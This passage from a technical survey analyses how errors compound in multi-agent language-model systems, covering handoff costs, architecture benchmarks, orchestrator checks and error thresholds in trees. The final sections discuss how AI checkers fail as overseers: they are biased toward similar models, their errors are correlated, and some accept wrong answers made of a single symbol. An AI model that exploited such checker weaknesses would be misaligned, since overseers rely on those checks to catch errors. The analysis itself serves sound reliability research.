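λ(k(t−1) − s),

but its handoff costs h. At step 2, it saves only 0.0005 for a cost of 0.02. The saving first exceeds the cost at step 12. By then the earlier handoffs have built up a deficit, so the whole chain breaks even later. To find out when, add up the savings and costs from step 2 to step L. Over those steps k(t−1) averages kL/2, and the total advantage of splitting is

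(L−1)(λkL/2 − λs − h).

This is positive when

L > 2(h + λs) / (λk).

In the example, the right-hand side is 2 × 0.0215 / 0.002 = 21.5, so one agent does better on ledgers of up to 21 transactions and the chain of one-step agents does better on longer ones. Anchan and Sen call this point the crossover depth, where depth means the number of steps in the chain, not levels of delegation. A less reliable handoff increases the crossover depth, and a failure rate that rises faster with context decreases it.

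If context has no effect on the failure rate, then λ = 0 and the advantage of splitting is −(L−1)h. Every handoff is then a pure loss, so a single agent does better at every length. This result matches the theorems in favour of a single agent, which make the same assumption about context.

### Steps per agent

Handing over after every transaction is wasteful, because each agent leaves while its context is still short. If each agent does m steps, the handoff costs h/m per step. The agent's own accumulated text adds λk(m+1)/2 per step on average. On a long task, the sum of the two is smallest when

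m = √(2h / (λk)),

which is √20 ≈ 4.5 in the example. The formula for g gives these success rates for a ledger of 100 transactions:

| Steps per agent | Handoffs | Chance that the whole ledger is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 4.8% |
| 4 | 24 | 16% |
| 5 | 19 | 16% |
| 10 | 9 | 12% |
| 20 | 4 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 0 | 0.002% |

Agents that take one step each do about as well as agents that take twenty. With one step each, the 99 handoffs would limit success to 14% even if every agent worked perfectly. Long chains of very short jobs therefore need handoffs that lose almost nothing, which is possible when the complete state of a task fits in a short message.

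The crossover also comes at a shorter ledger when each agent handles more transactions. On a ledger of eight, two agents with four transactions each beat a single agent (88.5% against 88.0%). The crossover at 22 applies only to agents that hand over after every transaction.

Real failure rates cannot rise linearly forever. If the log-loss levels off, splitting a long task makes success more likely when a fresh agent avoids more log-loss over its whole share of the work than one handoff adds. In an example from Anchan and Sen, no single step ever avoids enough to offset a handoff, so one-step agents never outperform a single agent, but agents with two steps each do so at every task length from 28 up.

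In this calculation, a single agent that writes itself a note and clears its context gets the same benefit, with the same drawback, as one that hands its work to a second agent. The calculation also covers parallel subagents, such as those that each research a batch of companies. A single agent that works through all the batches keeps the text from earlier batches in its context during later ones, even if it no longer needs that text.

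### The measured ledger

Anchan and Sen generated ledgers with a starting balance of 50,000 and about 400 tokens of text per transaction. Some transactions refer to earlier ones. A release returns money put on hold 3 to 12 steps before, and a reversal undoes an earlier deposit or withdrawal. Both identify the earlier transaction only by its ID, so the agent has to find the amount in its context or in the note.

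The model was gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, at its low reasoning setting. In one system, a single agent processed the whole ledger in one conversation. In the other, each agent processed five transactions and then wrote a note of about 300 tokens with the balance, the open holds and the last twelve transactions. Both systems worked on the same 100 ledgers at each of three lengths: 20, 50 and 100 transactions.

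The single agent's failure rate per step, not counting fees, rose from 2.1% with fewer than 2,000 tokens in context to 6.6% at 8,000 to 10,000 tokens, 23% at 20,000 to 25,000, and 68% above 36,000. The context still contained every amount the agent needed, so according to the information argument, the agent should have been at no disadvantage.

The curve leaves out fees because each fee is a percentage of the current balance, so after one mistake every later fee could count as wrong even if the agent calculated it correctly. In the split system, the failure rate on fees rose from 7% in the first ten transactions to 72% after the fiftieth, although each agent's context stayed short. When the preceding balance was right, agents failed on 5 of 91 early fees and 3 of 55 late ones. The apparent decline in accuracy came from inherited errors. The researchers therefore also left fees out of the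 handoff loss and the predictions. They graded every other step on whether it changed the balance by the right amount, so an inherited error did not count against it.

The researchers measured the handoff loss on another 100 ledgers. In each, an agent processed twelve transactions and then did the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once in a fresh one that started from a note. It failed on 5.2% of steps in the long conversation and on 2.0% with the note. Starting from the note helped overall, but less than the shorter context should have. The measured curve implied that log-loss would fall by 0.172 over the five transactions, but it fell by 0.146. The difference of 0.026 is the estimated effect of missing information. One note in 100 also failed to carry the balance forward, which adds 0.010 and brings the handoff loss to 0.036. Its 95% interval runs from −0.10 to 0.18, so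 the true loss could be zero or several times the estimate.

From the curve and the handoff loss, Anchan and Sen calculated that five-step agents should start to win at 10 transactions. They also calculated how often each system should get everything right except fees, with every note carrying the balance forward correctly:

| Transactions | Single agent, predicted | Single agent, observed | Split, predicted | Split, observed |
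|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The split system did better at all three lengths, and the differences are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.014 at 20 transactions, and lower at 50 and 100). It also reached the exact final balance more often, by 64% to 49% at 20 transactions, 18% to 4% at 50 and 10% to 0% at 100. Even with splitting, nine out of ten ledgers with 100 transactions ended with the wrong balance.

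The predictions for the split system are the stronger test, because its success rates were not among the inputs. The curve came from the same single-agent runs that the model predicts, so the single-agent comparison mainly tests whether step failures combine as if they were independent. The single agent did slightly better than predicted at 20 and 50 transactions, which would happen if failures clustered on hard ledgers, as in the earlier mixture of easy and hard tasks.

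The researchers chose their final method of analysis after all the runs were complete, having first tried another, so the forecasts were not made in advance. More seriously, they did not test near the crossover. When they resampled the data, the estimated crossover ranged from 6 to 27 transactions, and the shortest ledgers they tested had 20. The model predicts that a single agent will win on a short ledger, but no run showed this. Anyone who assumed that splitting always helps would have picked the right winner all three times.

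Each call could generate at most 512 tokens. The single agent reached that limit in 5.1% of its calls, and the split system in 0.13%. Excluding every ledger with such a call doesn't change which system did better, but at 100 transactions it leaves only 12 of the 100 ledgers. The token budgets were equal per step but not in total, because the split system's notes were extra. On ledgers of 20 transactions, the split system generated twice as many tokens as the single agent. At 100 transactions the totals were nearly the same, so extra tokens can't explain the split system's advantage at that length.

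Longer notes seem to reduce the loss at handoff. The estimated loss was 0.077 with notes averaging 137 tokens, 0.036 with 183 and 0.015 with 255. Lengthening the notes from 183 to 255 tokens would save 0.021 at the handoff and, at the slope measured for short contexts, add only about 0.003 to the log-loss of the next five steps. The estimates are too uncertain to determine the best length, but they don't support making notes as short as possible.

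### Other tasks and models

The experiment covers one model and one kind of task, and a pilot study with the same model shows how much the curve depends on the task. Anchan and Sen gave gpt-oss-20b short arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose. It got 5.5% of the answers wrong with almost no added text and 6.0% wrong with the most, so handing over would only lose information. But the instructions at the top of the context also required a final line in a fixed format, and the share of responses without that line rose from 0% to 25.5%. At the greatest length, 51 responses lacked the line, and 47 of those still had the right number. A fresh agent could have helped only if a missing line counts as a failure, and even then, repeating the instruction next to the question might take less work than a handoff.

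*When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026), a preprint, covers more tasks. It compares multi-agent systems with single agents on six benchmark measures and three models, and groups the results by an estimate of how much information the agents must pass on. The multi-agent system led in all nine comparisons where the agents had almost nothing to pass on, but in only four of the nine where they had more. With Qwen3.5-27B, the most capable of the three models, it led in none of the comparisons in this second group. Handoff losses would produce this pattern.

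Stronger models also gained less from splitting on some tasks that needed little communication. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the multi-agent system's lead shrank from 19 percentage points with Qwen2.5-7B to 2 with Qwen3.5-27B. Better use of long contexts would have this effect, because if the failure rate rises more slowly with context length, tasks must be longer before splitting helps. But a stronger model may also leave less room for improvement, and the comparison does not measure how each model's failure rate changes with context length.

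## Five agent architectures compared in 260 configurations

The ledger experiment used one small model and one kind of task. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) presents a much broader comparison by Google and academic researchers. It covers 180 configurations, each combining one model, one architecture and one benchmark. The latest version of the underlying preprint covers 260 configurations on six benchmarks.

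The main models were OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. All three companies have since released stronger models, so the success rates are out of date, and the gaps between architectures may have changed too.

### What the researchers compared

The researchers set a single agent against four kinds of team, normally with three working agents each:

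- Independent: the agents work in parallel without communicating, and the system joins their outputs at the end.
- Centralised: an orchestrator directs three subagents for up to five rounds and combines their reports. This is a delegation hierarchy with depth 1 and fan-out 3.
- Decentralised: the agents debate one another for three rounds and try to reach a consensus.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the subagents, which can also send each other a limited number of messages.

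The three agents in the "Independent" architecture do not communicate with each other, but they run on the same model and may well make the same mistakes, so their errors are not necessarily statistically independent. The system concatenates their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so it cannot correct one wrong answer when the other two are right. Its poor scores are therefore not evidence against majority voting.

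All systems had the same tools and an average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. A team had to split this budget among its agents, so some of a team's deficit may come from each agent doing less work rather than from compounding errors. However, the budget seems not to have covered all tokens. In the first version of the preprint, the single agent and the centralised team succeeded about equally often, but the single agent's success per 1,000 tokens was three times as high, so the team must have used about three times as many tokens by that count. The team also took 27.7 turns on average, compared with 7.2 for the single agent.

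### Results by task

The table shows average success rates. The first four rows use figures from the first version, and the last two are averages over the nine models the latest version lists for those benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
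| Workbench (office tasks) | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | 35% | 28% | 32% |

The extremes are usually quoted as relative changes, +80.8% for the centralised team on Finance Agent and −70% for independent agents on PlanCraft. In percentage points, these are a gain of 28 and a loss of 40. Hybrid teams also gained on Finance Agent, where they scored 60%, and lost on PlanCraft, where they scored 35%.

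A Finance Agent question can often be split among agents, with one studying revenue, another costs and a third the company's competitors. The parts still form a series if the answer needs all three, but they are separable because no agent needs another's result before it can start.

In PlanCraft, an agent must craft an item from the materials in its inventory, and each action changes what is available for the next. All four kinds of team did worse than a single agent. Splitting the sequential ledger had helped because the single agent's context grew long. In PlanCraft, a single agent had at most ten iterations per task, so fresh contexts could help little, and each handoff could still lose information.

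Kim and Liu attribute the losses on PlanCraft to communication, which they say left too little of the budget for the task. That may explain why the centralised team fell to 28%, but the independent agents never communicated and still did worst. Their smaller individual budgets and the lack of any way to choose among three plans are more plausible causes of their result.

The two software benchmarks provide weaker evidence than the other four. The researchers ran only 20 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks and 20 of Terminal-Bench's 86, so each task changes the score by five percentage points. A model that solved half the tasks has a 95% interval from 30% to 70%. The other benchmarks had 50 or 100 tasks each.

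A separate test on BrowseComp-Plus mixed stronger and weaker models in centralised teams. A weak orchestrator with strong subagents succeeded on 21% of tasks with OpenAI models, 42% with Anthropic's and 23% with Google's. A strong orchestrator with weak subagents succeeded on 19%, 37% and 18%. A series model predicts that the first arrangement will do better if the roles are equally hard, because three weak subagents add more log-loss than one weak orchestrator. The differences are small for 100 tasks, but their direction is the same for all three companies. All six mixed teams did worse than a team using only the stronger model.

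The best fan-out also depended on the model. In tests with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while centralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five.

### Two ratios called error amplification

The study's most widely quoted result is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. Kim and Liu describe error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. A rate in that sense cannot exceed 100%, so 17.2 must measure something else. The first version of the preprint defines it as

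A = E_team / E_single,

where E is an error rate, and calls the ratio a relative failure probability. If E is the share of tasks that a system fails, the average success rates on the first four benchmarks are enough to calculate it. A single agent succeeded 46.6% of the time and independent agents 37.0%, so

A = (1 − 0.370) / (1 − 0.466) = 0.630 / 0.534 = 1.18.

Independent agents failed 18% more often, not 17 times as often. Even a team that failed every task would have a ratio of only 1 / 0.534, or 1.87. The same calculation for the other teams gives:

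| Architecture | Published error amplification | Ratio of task failure rates |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 1.01 |

The centralised team failed tasks about as often as a single agent, although the published figure suggests it was more than four times worse. For independent agents, the ratio of failures to a single agent's varies by benchmark. It is 1.16 on BrowseComp-Plus and SWE-bench Verified, 1.19 on Workbench and 1.92 on PlanCraft, but 0.69 on Finance Agent, where the team did better than a single agent.

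The latest version calls the published figures "trace-level", meaning that they describe the text agents write while they work, not the share of tasks they fail. The researchers use validators for each subject to find factual errors in these traces, and they normalise their measures per turn and per token. They also label each token in the agents' reasoning as unique to one agent, shared by two or more, or contradictory. The amplification figure compares the team's error rate in the traces with the single agent's. An agent can correct many errors in its working before it answers, and a single error in the final step can fail the task, so a trace-level ratio can't replace ε in the formula for a chain or a tree.

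The labels are also questionable. Two statements count as contradictory when their BERTScore, an automatic measure of text similarity, is below 0.3. But "revenue rose" and "revenue fell" contradict each other despite being similar texts, and statements on unrelated subjects may have low similarity without conflicting.

Other error rates in the first version are hard to reconcile with an amplification of 17.2. The researchers also calculate error absorption, (E_single − E_team) / E_single, which equals 1 − A if E means the same thing in both formulas. They report that independent agents made 4.6% more factual errors than a single agent, and that the other three kinds of team made 22.7% fewer on average. Those are ratios of 1.05 and 0.77.

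The breakdown by type of error agrees with the smaller ratios, since no type was close to 17 times as frequent among independent agents as in the baseline. Independent agents contradicted themselves in 16.8% of cases, within the baseline range of 12.3% to 18.7%. Their rates of numerical drift (23.2%) and omitted context (24.1%) were also within the baseline ranges. Centralised teams reduced omitted context to 8.3%, which is some evidence that an orchestrator can contain errors by checking reports.

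*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026), a single-author preprint, quotes the 17.2 and 4.4 alongside a theorem that splitting a task into n independent subtasks can multiply the probability of failure by at most n. This is Boole's inequality for subtasks with equal failure rates. For three agents the limit is 3, so the trace-level figure of 17.2 can't be an instance of the theorem's ratio.

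### Predicting which architecture will win

The researchers also fitted a regression that predicts a configuration's success rate from 19 terms, including the model's capability, the number of tools, the number of agents and the single agent's success rate. Error amplification did not significantly predict success by itself. In the paper's first version, its interaction with the number of tools was significant (p = 0.007). In the latest version, only three terms remain significant after a correction for testing 19 hypotheses, and none involves amplification.

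The regression may be unable to isolate the effect of amplification. Its amplification values ranged from 1.0 to 17.2, the same range as the architecture averages. If every configuration was assigned the average for its architecture, the regression can't separate amplification from other differences between architectures, such as their use of turns and messages.

The best-known practical rule from the regression is that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. In the first version, the two terms that contain the number of agents n and the single agent's success rate P add up to

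(0.063 − 0.408 P) × log(1 + n),

with P and the logarithm in standardised units. The bracket is zero at P = 0.154, which the researchers convert to a success rate of about 45%. Above that point, the formula predicts that adding agents lowers performance if everything else stays the same.

The benchmark averages fit this rule only loosely. A single agent succeeded on just 34% of Terminal-Bench tasks, yet three of the four kinds of team did worse. Single agents did about equally well on PlanCraft and Workbench, but decentralised teams scored 24 percentage points lower than single agents on PlanCraft and 3.5 points higher on Workbench. Whether a task can be split into separate parts seems to matter more than how often a single agent succeeds at it.

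The researchers call this saturation effect their most robust finding and cite p = 0.004, after adjusting for similarities between configurations on the same benchmark. But that p-value is for the single agent's success rate, which the first version treats as a measure of task difficulty. The interaction that tests whether extra agents help less when a single agent does well has p = 0.105. On SWE-bench Verified, weak models did tend to gain from teams and strong ones to lose. GPT-5 nano rose from 5% alone to 35% in a centralised team, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 70% to 50%. With only 20 tasks, chance would produce some of this pattern, because a model that scores low alone through bad luck will tend to score higher on its next attempt under any architecture.

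The regression's accuracy has fallen since the paper's first version. Its cross-validated R², the share of variation in success rates it predicts for configurations left out of the fit, was 0.513 with four benchmarks and 180 configurations. With six benchmarks and 260 configurations, it is 0.373, or 0.413 with a measure of model capability based on agent tasks. The first version also reported an R² of 0.89 for predictions on a benchmark left out of the fit. In the latest version, the researchers acknowledge that absolute success rates are hard to predict on such a benchmark.

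The paper reports that the regression still correctly predicts the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations from the benchmarks it was fitted on. It was less accurate for three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. It predicted that the hybrid team would be best for all three, with a success rate of 56%. The hybrid teams achieved 39% to 44%, and a centralised or decentralised team was best for each model. With GPT-5.2, independent agents did worse than a single agent (35% against 45%), but they did slightly better than a single agent with both Gemini models.

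The first public code release, *ybkim95/agent-scaling* (2026), appeared in May 2026. According to the preprint, the repository has results for every task in all 260 configurations, so other researchers can recalculate the ratios of task failure rates. It includes only a representative selection of the agents' traces, which makes the 17.2 figure harder to check.

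## Orchestrators that check what subagents report

In Kim and Liu's comparison, centralised teams omitted less context than independent agents but failed about as many tasks as a single agent. An orchestrator that reads its subagents' reports may therefore still pass on many of their errors. The benefit of checking depends on how many wrong reports the orchestrator catches and what it does after rejecting one.

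### One check and one retry

Suppose a report is wrong with probability e, either because the subagent made a mistake or because it relied on something wrong. The check recall, q, is the probability that a check catches a wrong report. When that happens, the orchestrator asks for one new attempt, which is wrong with probability r, and accepts it unchecked. An error survives if the check misses it or if the retry also fails, so the remaining failure rate is

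e(1−q) + e·q·r.

Anchan and Sen use this formula to add checks to their model of split tasks. With e = 20%, q = 80% and r = 20%, the failure rate falls from 20% to 7.2%. Missed errors account for 4 percentage points and failed retries for the other 3.2. If the orchestrator also checked every retry and continued until one passed, the rate would fall only to 4.8%, because each new attempt could contain another error that the check misses.

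The retry is usually more likely to fail than the first attempt, because most failures are on hard tasks. In the earlier mixture of easy tasks (1% failure) and hard ones (20%), 95% of the failures are on the hard tasks, so r is 19% although the average failure rate is 10.5%. A common cause, such as a brief that names the wrong share index, can raise r much further, because a retry with the same brief repeats the error.

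If the retry is as likely to fail as the first attempt (r = e), the chance of success becomes (1−e)(1+qe), so the check reduces log-loss by ln(1+qe). Checks are therefore most useful where failures are most likely. In the ledger experiment, the single agent failed 2.1% of the time on early steps and 68% of the time on late ones. A check with q = 90% would reduce the log-loss of an early step by about 0.02 and that of a late step by about 0.48. Anchan and Sen also count the tokens used by the check and the retry against the token budget, so checking is worthwhile only if it lowers log-loss more than using the same tokens on the original work would.

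### False alarms

The formula leaves out false alarms, in which the check rejects a right report. In practice these happen at some rate f. Each one leads to an extra attempt and may replace a right report with a wrong one.

If the retry is a fresh attempt at the same item, a wrong report followed by a right one is as likely as the reverse. Each sequence has probability e(1−r). The check turns a share q of the first sequence into successes and a share f of the second into failures, which leaves a failure rate of

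e − e(1−r)(q−f).

Checking therefore reduces failures only if q is greater than f. In the example above, a false-alarm rate of 10% raises the remaining failure rate from 7.2% to 8.8%. A check that rejects everything has perfect recall, but its false-alarm rate is also 100%, so it doubles the work without reducing failures.

Some language models flag everything they check. *FinVerBench* (2026) tested models on financial statements with inserted errors, and in seven of fourteen complete runs the model flagged every statement, including the clean ones. Claude Sonnet 4 found all 62 observable errors and raised no false alarms on 43 clean statements, although a checker with a 7% false-alarm rate would have about a 1-in-20 chance of raising none. *VerifierBench* (2026) found that some checking programs written by models rejected every test case for their task, which accounted for part of the false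 rejections.

False alarms matter most when errors are rare. *HALLMARK* (2026) evaluates checkers that look for invented citations. Models that could make five database lookups caught 97% to 99% of them, compared with 82% for a cautious rule-based program. But they flagged 43% to 48% of the genuine citations, compared with 5% for the program, because they tended to flag an entry if any one database had no match for it. If 2% of citations are invented, only about one in 23 flags from a checker with q = 98% and f = 45% is correct, compared with one in four from the rule-based program.

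Which checker is better depends on what the orchestrator does with flagged items. If it replaces each one once, without checking the replacement, the program is better despite its lower recall, because q−f is 77% for the program and about 53% for the models. If it also checks replacements and continues until one passes, the models leave 0.07% of items wrong and the program leaves 0.4%, but the models need about 1.9 attempts per item and the program needs 1.07. This calculation treats each false alarm as independent, but a genuine citation that is missing from a database will fail every time, so the orchestrator might never accept it.

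*E-valuator* (2025) notes that existing agent verifiers have no guarantee on their false-alarm rate and proposes a statistical method for controlling it.

### How much model checkers catch

Recall measurements are less encouraging for agents' own mistakes than for inserted errors. *AndroidFlux* (2026) tested a two-stage check on agents that operate mobile phones. A detector model read ten screenshots at a time, together with the agent's actions, and proposed possible errors. A verifier model rechecked these and identified the step where the run first went wrong. Between 80% and 95% of the identified steps were correct, but recall ranged from 38% on runs by Mobile-Agent-v3-32B to 70% on runs by Qwen3-VL-2B. The researchers deliberately traded recall for precision, so another setting might catch more errors. Because the checking method was the same throughout, the range also shows that recall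 depends on the worker as well as the checker.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifiers used in training, reports how often verifiers wrongly accept or reject answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. One language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A specialised scoring model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

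| Checker | Recall (q) | False-alarm rate (f) | q − f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model verifier, MATH-500 | 66% | 16% | 50% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, corrupted answers | 98% | 39% | 59% |
| Models with lookups, citations | 97–99% | 43–48% | 49–56% |
| Rule-based program, citations | 82% | 5% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, financial statements | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The tasks differ too much to rank the checkers. The wrong answers in the AceMath test were synthetic corruptions, and the errors in the financial statements were inserted, so both may have been easier to find than a subagent's own plausible mistakes.

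A checker can also choose among several attempts instead of rejecting one. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench V2, and Gemini 2.5 Flash selected one. This raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%, while perfect selection would have given 92.1%. The checker achieved 38% of the possible gain, though it was an older model than the one it judged.

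### A check at every level

In a deeper hierarchy, a missed error can pass through several checks on its way up. The following derivation is an illustration and does not come from measurements. Let e now be the chance that a report is still wrong after its check. An agent that combines b such reports produces a right one if its own step succeeds and all its inputs are right, which has probability (1−ε)(1−e)^b. The agent above checks this new report. If every error it catches is fully repaired, the error rate one level up is

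e′ = (1−q)[1 − (1−ε)(1−e)^b].

For small error rates this is close to (1−q)(ε + be). Each level adds about ε(1−q) of new error and multiplies the inherited error by b(1−q). If b(1−q) is below 1, the inherited part shrinks at every level and the rate settles near

ε(1−q) / (1 − b(1−q)).

It then stays close to ε(1−q) at any depth, unless b(1−q) is itself close to 1. If b(1−q) is above 1, errors from below grow faster than the checks remove them. With a step failure rate of 1% and a fan-out of 4, the recursion gives these error rates:

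| Levels below the reporting agent | No checks | q = 60% | q = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.4% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 5% | 1.0% | 0.14% |
| 2 | 19% | 2.0% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 57% | 3.5% | 0.16% |
| 5 | 100% | 8.6% | 0.16% |
| 10 | 100% | 27% | 0.17% |

With four subagents and a recall q of 90%, b(1−q) is 0.4 and the rate settles near 0.17%. If q falls to 60%, b(1−q) is 1.6 and the rate climbs towards 31%. An orchestrator with more subagents needs a better check, because recall must exceed 1 − 1/b to stay below the threshold, which is 75% for four subagents and 90% for ten. Recall of 38% to 70%, as in *AndroidFlux*, would be too low for four subagents.

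In shallow hierarchies the threshold matters less. With two levels below the reporting agent, even the weaker check lowers the error rate from 19% to 2%. The table assumes that somebody checks the top agent's answer. Without that check, the final error rate is 1/(1−q) times as high, or about 1.7% instead of 0.17% in the deep tree with q = 90%.

Full repair is a strong assumption. If a repair fails with probability r, then 1−q becomes 1−q(1−r) throughout. For q = 90% and b = 4, the tree crosses the threshold once r exceeds about 17%. If an agent only repeats its own step with the same four reports, the repair fails whenever one of those reports is wrong. The orchestrator must then find the faulty report or rerun the whole branch, which contains 21 agents if there are two levels below the agent.

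### Thresholds for noisy votes and relays

The best-known threshold of this kind dates from 1956, when the mathematician John von Neumann showed that a machine built from unreliable parts can compute reliably if the noise in each part is low enough. His method relied on many copies of each signal rather than on checks that catch and repair errors.

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, by Liu, Kong and Pei, derives a similar threshold for agents. In their tree, every bottom-level agent votes on the same yes-or-no question, and each agent above takes the majority of b messages. A message reverses its vote with probability δ. If μ is an agent's advantage over chance, meaning twice its accuracy minus one, each message multiplies μ by 1−2δ. When μ is small, a majority of three independent votes multiplies it by 1.5. A weak advantage therefore grows from level to level only if

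1.5(1−2δ) > 1,

or δ < 1/6. With δ = 5%, a deep tree approaches 99% accuracy, even if its bottom-level agents are only slightly better than chance. With δ = 20%, it sinks towards 50%, no better than a coin toss.

Correlation among the three children lowers the threshold. If they share a single vote half of the time, the multiplier falls from 1.5 to 1.25, so the tree can tolerate only δ < 10%. With δ = 5%, its accuracy levels off at 91%.

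Fan-out has opposite effects in voting trees and checked trees. Going from three voters to five raises the tolerable noise from 17% to 23%, because each extra vote is more evidence about the same question. In a checked tree, each extra subagent handles another part of the task and adds another way for the result to be wrong.

Liu, Kong and Pei also explain why a hierarchy might be needed. With unlimited context, a star, in which one orchestrator reads every message directly, would do at least as well as any tree, as the theorem by Ao and colleagues implies. But an orchestrator with room for 100,000 tokens can read only 50 reports of 2,000 tokens each. A tree avoids that limit but requires more handoffs. When agents estimate a number and the orchestrator averages the estimates, even a very large star still has a fraction ρ of a single agent's mean squared error, where ρ is the correlation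 between the agents' errors.

When agents only relay an answer, it becomes less accurate with every handoff. If each relay has a 5% chance of flipping a yes-or-no answer (δ = 5%), an answer that starts out 90% accurate is 74% accurate after five relays and 64% after ten. An intermediate agent helps only if it adds evidence, for example from a search or a check. The researchers tested their predictions only in synthetic simulations, not with language models.

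### Errors along a chain of language models

Language models in a chain can also revise what they receive. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 250 chains of two models and 250 chains of three on ten subjects, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each model saw the original prompt and all earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. The researchers split the answers into single claims and scored each answer for factual inconsistency, using reference facts and a language-model judge.

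In the three-model chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last (lower is better), but the experiment cannot separate the effect of depth from differences between the models. The published averages imply that each model always held the same position. LLaMA-3-70B's overall average, 0.272413, is identical to that of the last agent in the longer chains, and GPT-5.3's, 0.417564, is exactly the mean of the two first-agent averages. The last answers may therefore have scored better because LLaMA wrote them. Revision may also explain part of the decline, since a baseline in which one model revised its own answer scored 0.371, compared with 0.418 for a single answer.

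Factual accuracy, which the researchers measured separately, fell slightly from 78.9% to 76.9% along the three-model chains. Their analysis of individual claims suggests why. Of the transitions they classified between one answer and the next, 54.6% corrected or weakened the error, and only 7.3% made it worse. But in 15.2%, the next model deleted the claim or "overcorrected" it by distorting or removing something true. Overcorrection has the same effect as a false alarm followed by a bad retry.

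### Finding the faulty part

Overlapping checks can show which part of an answer is wrong and needs repair. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, model this with the theory of error-correcting codes, which recover the missing bits of a message from other bits. They divide a task into claims that are each true or false. Some agents judge single claims, while others check whether the claims in a small group are consistent with each other. Information is missing when an agent abstains, a check returns no verdict, or a message between agents is lost.

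Their example is a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. Steps 1 and 2 write the numbers as 2k and 2j, step 3 wrongly adds them to get 2(k+j+1), and step 4 concludes that the sum is even. The agents assigned to steps 1 and 2 confirm them, but those assigned to steps 3 and 4 abstain. Three further checks each cover a group of steps:

- The check on steps 1 and 4 passes, so step 4 must be valid.
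- The check on steps 1, 2 and 3 fails. Steps 1 and 2 are valid, so step 3 must contain the error.
- The check on steps 2, 3 and 4 times out, but the others have already found the error.

A passing check confirms every step it covers, but a failing check identifies the error only when all the other steps in its group are known to be valid. If the agent for step 2 had also abstained, the failed check would not have shown whether the error was in step 2 or step 3. If the failed check had timed out instead, step 3 would have had no verdict. If its message had been lost, the system would have found the error but not passed it on.

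For large networks in which each check covers only a few claims, Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik calculate the share of claims that remain unresolved and prove that recovery has a threshold. The three kinds of loss do not combine into a single noise level, so a better check can't always substitute for a more reliable message. Some small clusters of claims stay unresolved however many rounds the agents run, but extra checks that separate the claims in a cluster can resolve it.

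The theory assumes that every verdict an agent returns is correct. This is reasonable for a program that verifies formal proofs, but less so for a language model that judges a research report. The orchestrator can see where a verdict is missing, but the errors in the checked tree are dangerous because a check has approved them. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik state that their theory does not cover confidently wrong messages or correlated failures.

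### Blind spots shared by worker and checker

A subagent may believe that a former director still sits on a company's board. A checker with the same false belief will approve the report. If a share s of errors is invisible to both worker and checker, and the check catches the others with probability q, its effective recall is

q(1−s).

Anchan and Sen use the same correction, with s as the probability that worker and checker share the cause of the failure. In the tree with a fan-out of 4, q = 90% and s = 30% give an effective recall of 63%. Using this recall in place of q makes b(1−q) equal to 1.48, so the error rate climbs towards 26% instead of settling near 0.17%. Even a check that caught every visible error would have an effective recall of 70%, below the 75% the tree needs. With a fan-out of 2, the original check with q = 90% would be good enough.

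The correction applies only when the measured q leaves out shared blind spots. Tests with inserted errors probably leave them out, because the worker did not make those errors. Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score on financial statements is therefore weak evidence of how well it would check reports written by another copy of itself. Recall measured on the worker's own mistakes already reflects the shared blind spots, so multiplying it by 1−s would count them twice.

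*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found evidence that language models judge similar models too favourably. It compared the scores that judges gave to other models with how similar those models were to the judge, using a measure of similarity that adjusts for how often two accurate models agree because both are right. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84 across all judges. Some of this could arise because models that resemble a capable judge are better, but the relationship remained significant after the researchers controlled for accuracy, even for the best judge. It was stronger for small judges. The study does not provide a value for s, because a judge can give generous scores and still notice particular errors, but it is a reason for concern where subagents run on the same model as the orchestrator.

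Adding more checkers helps less when their errors are correlated. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the errors of nine leading judges are so correlated that together the judges are worth about two independent votes. The survey also reports that several models accept wrong answers consisting only of a single symbol or a generic opening phrase. Llama-3-70B accepted such answers 81% of the time on average, and GPT-4o accepted them 15% of the time.

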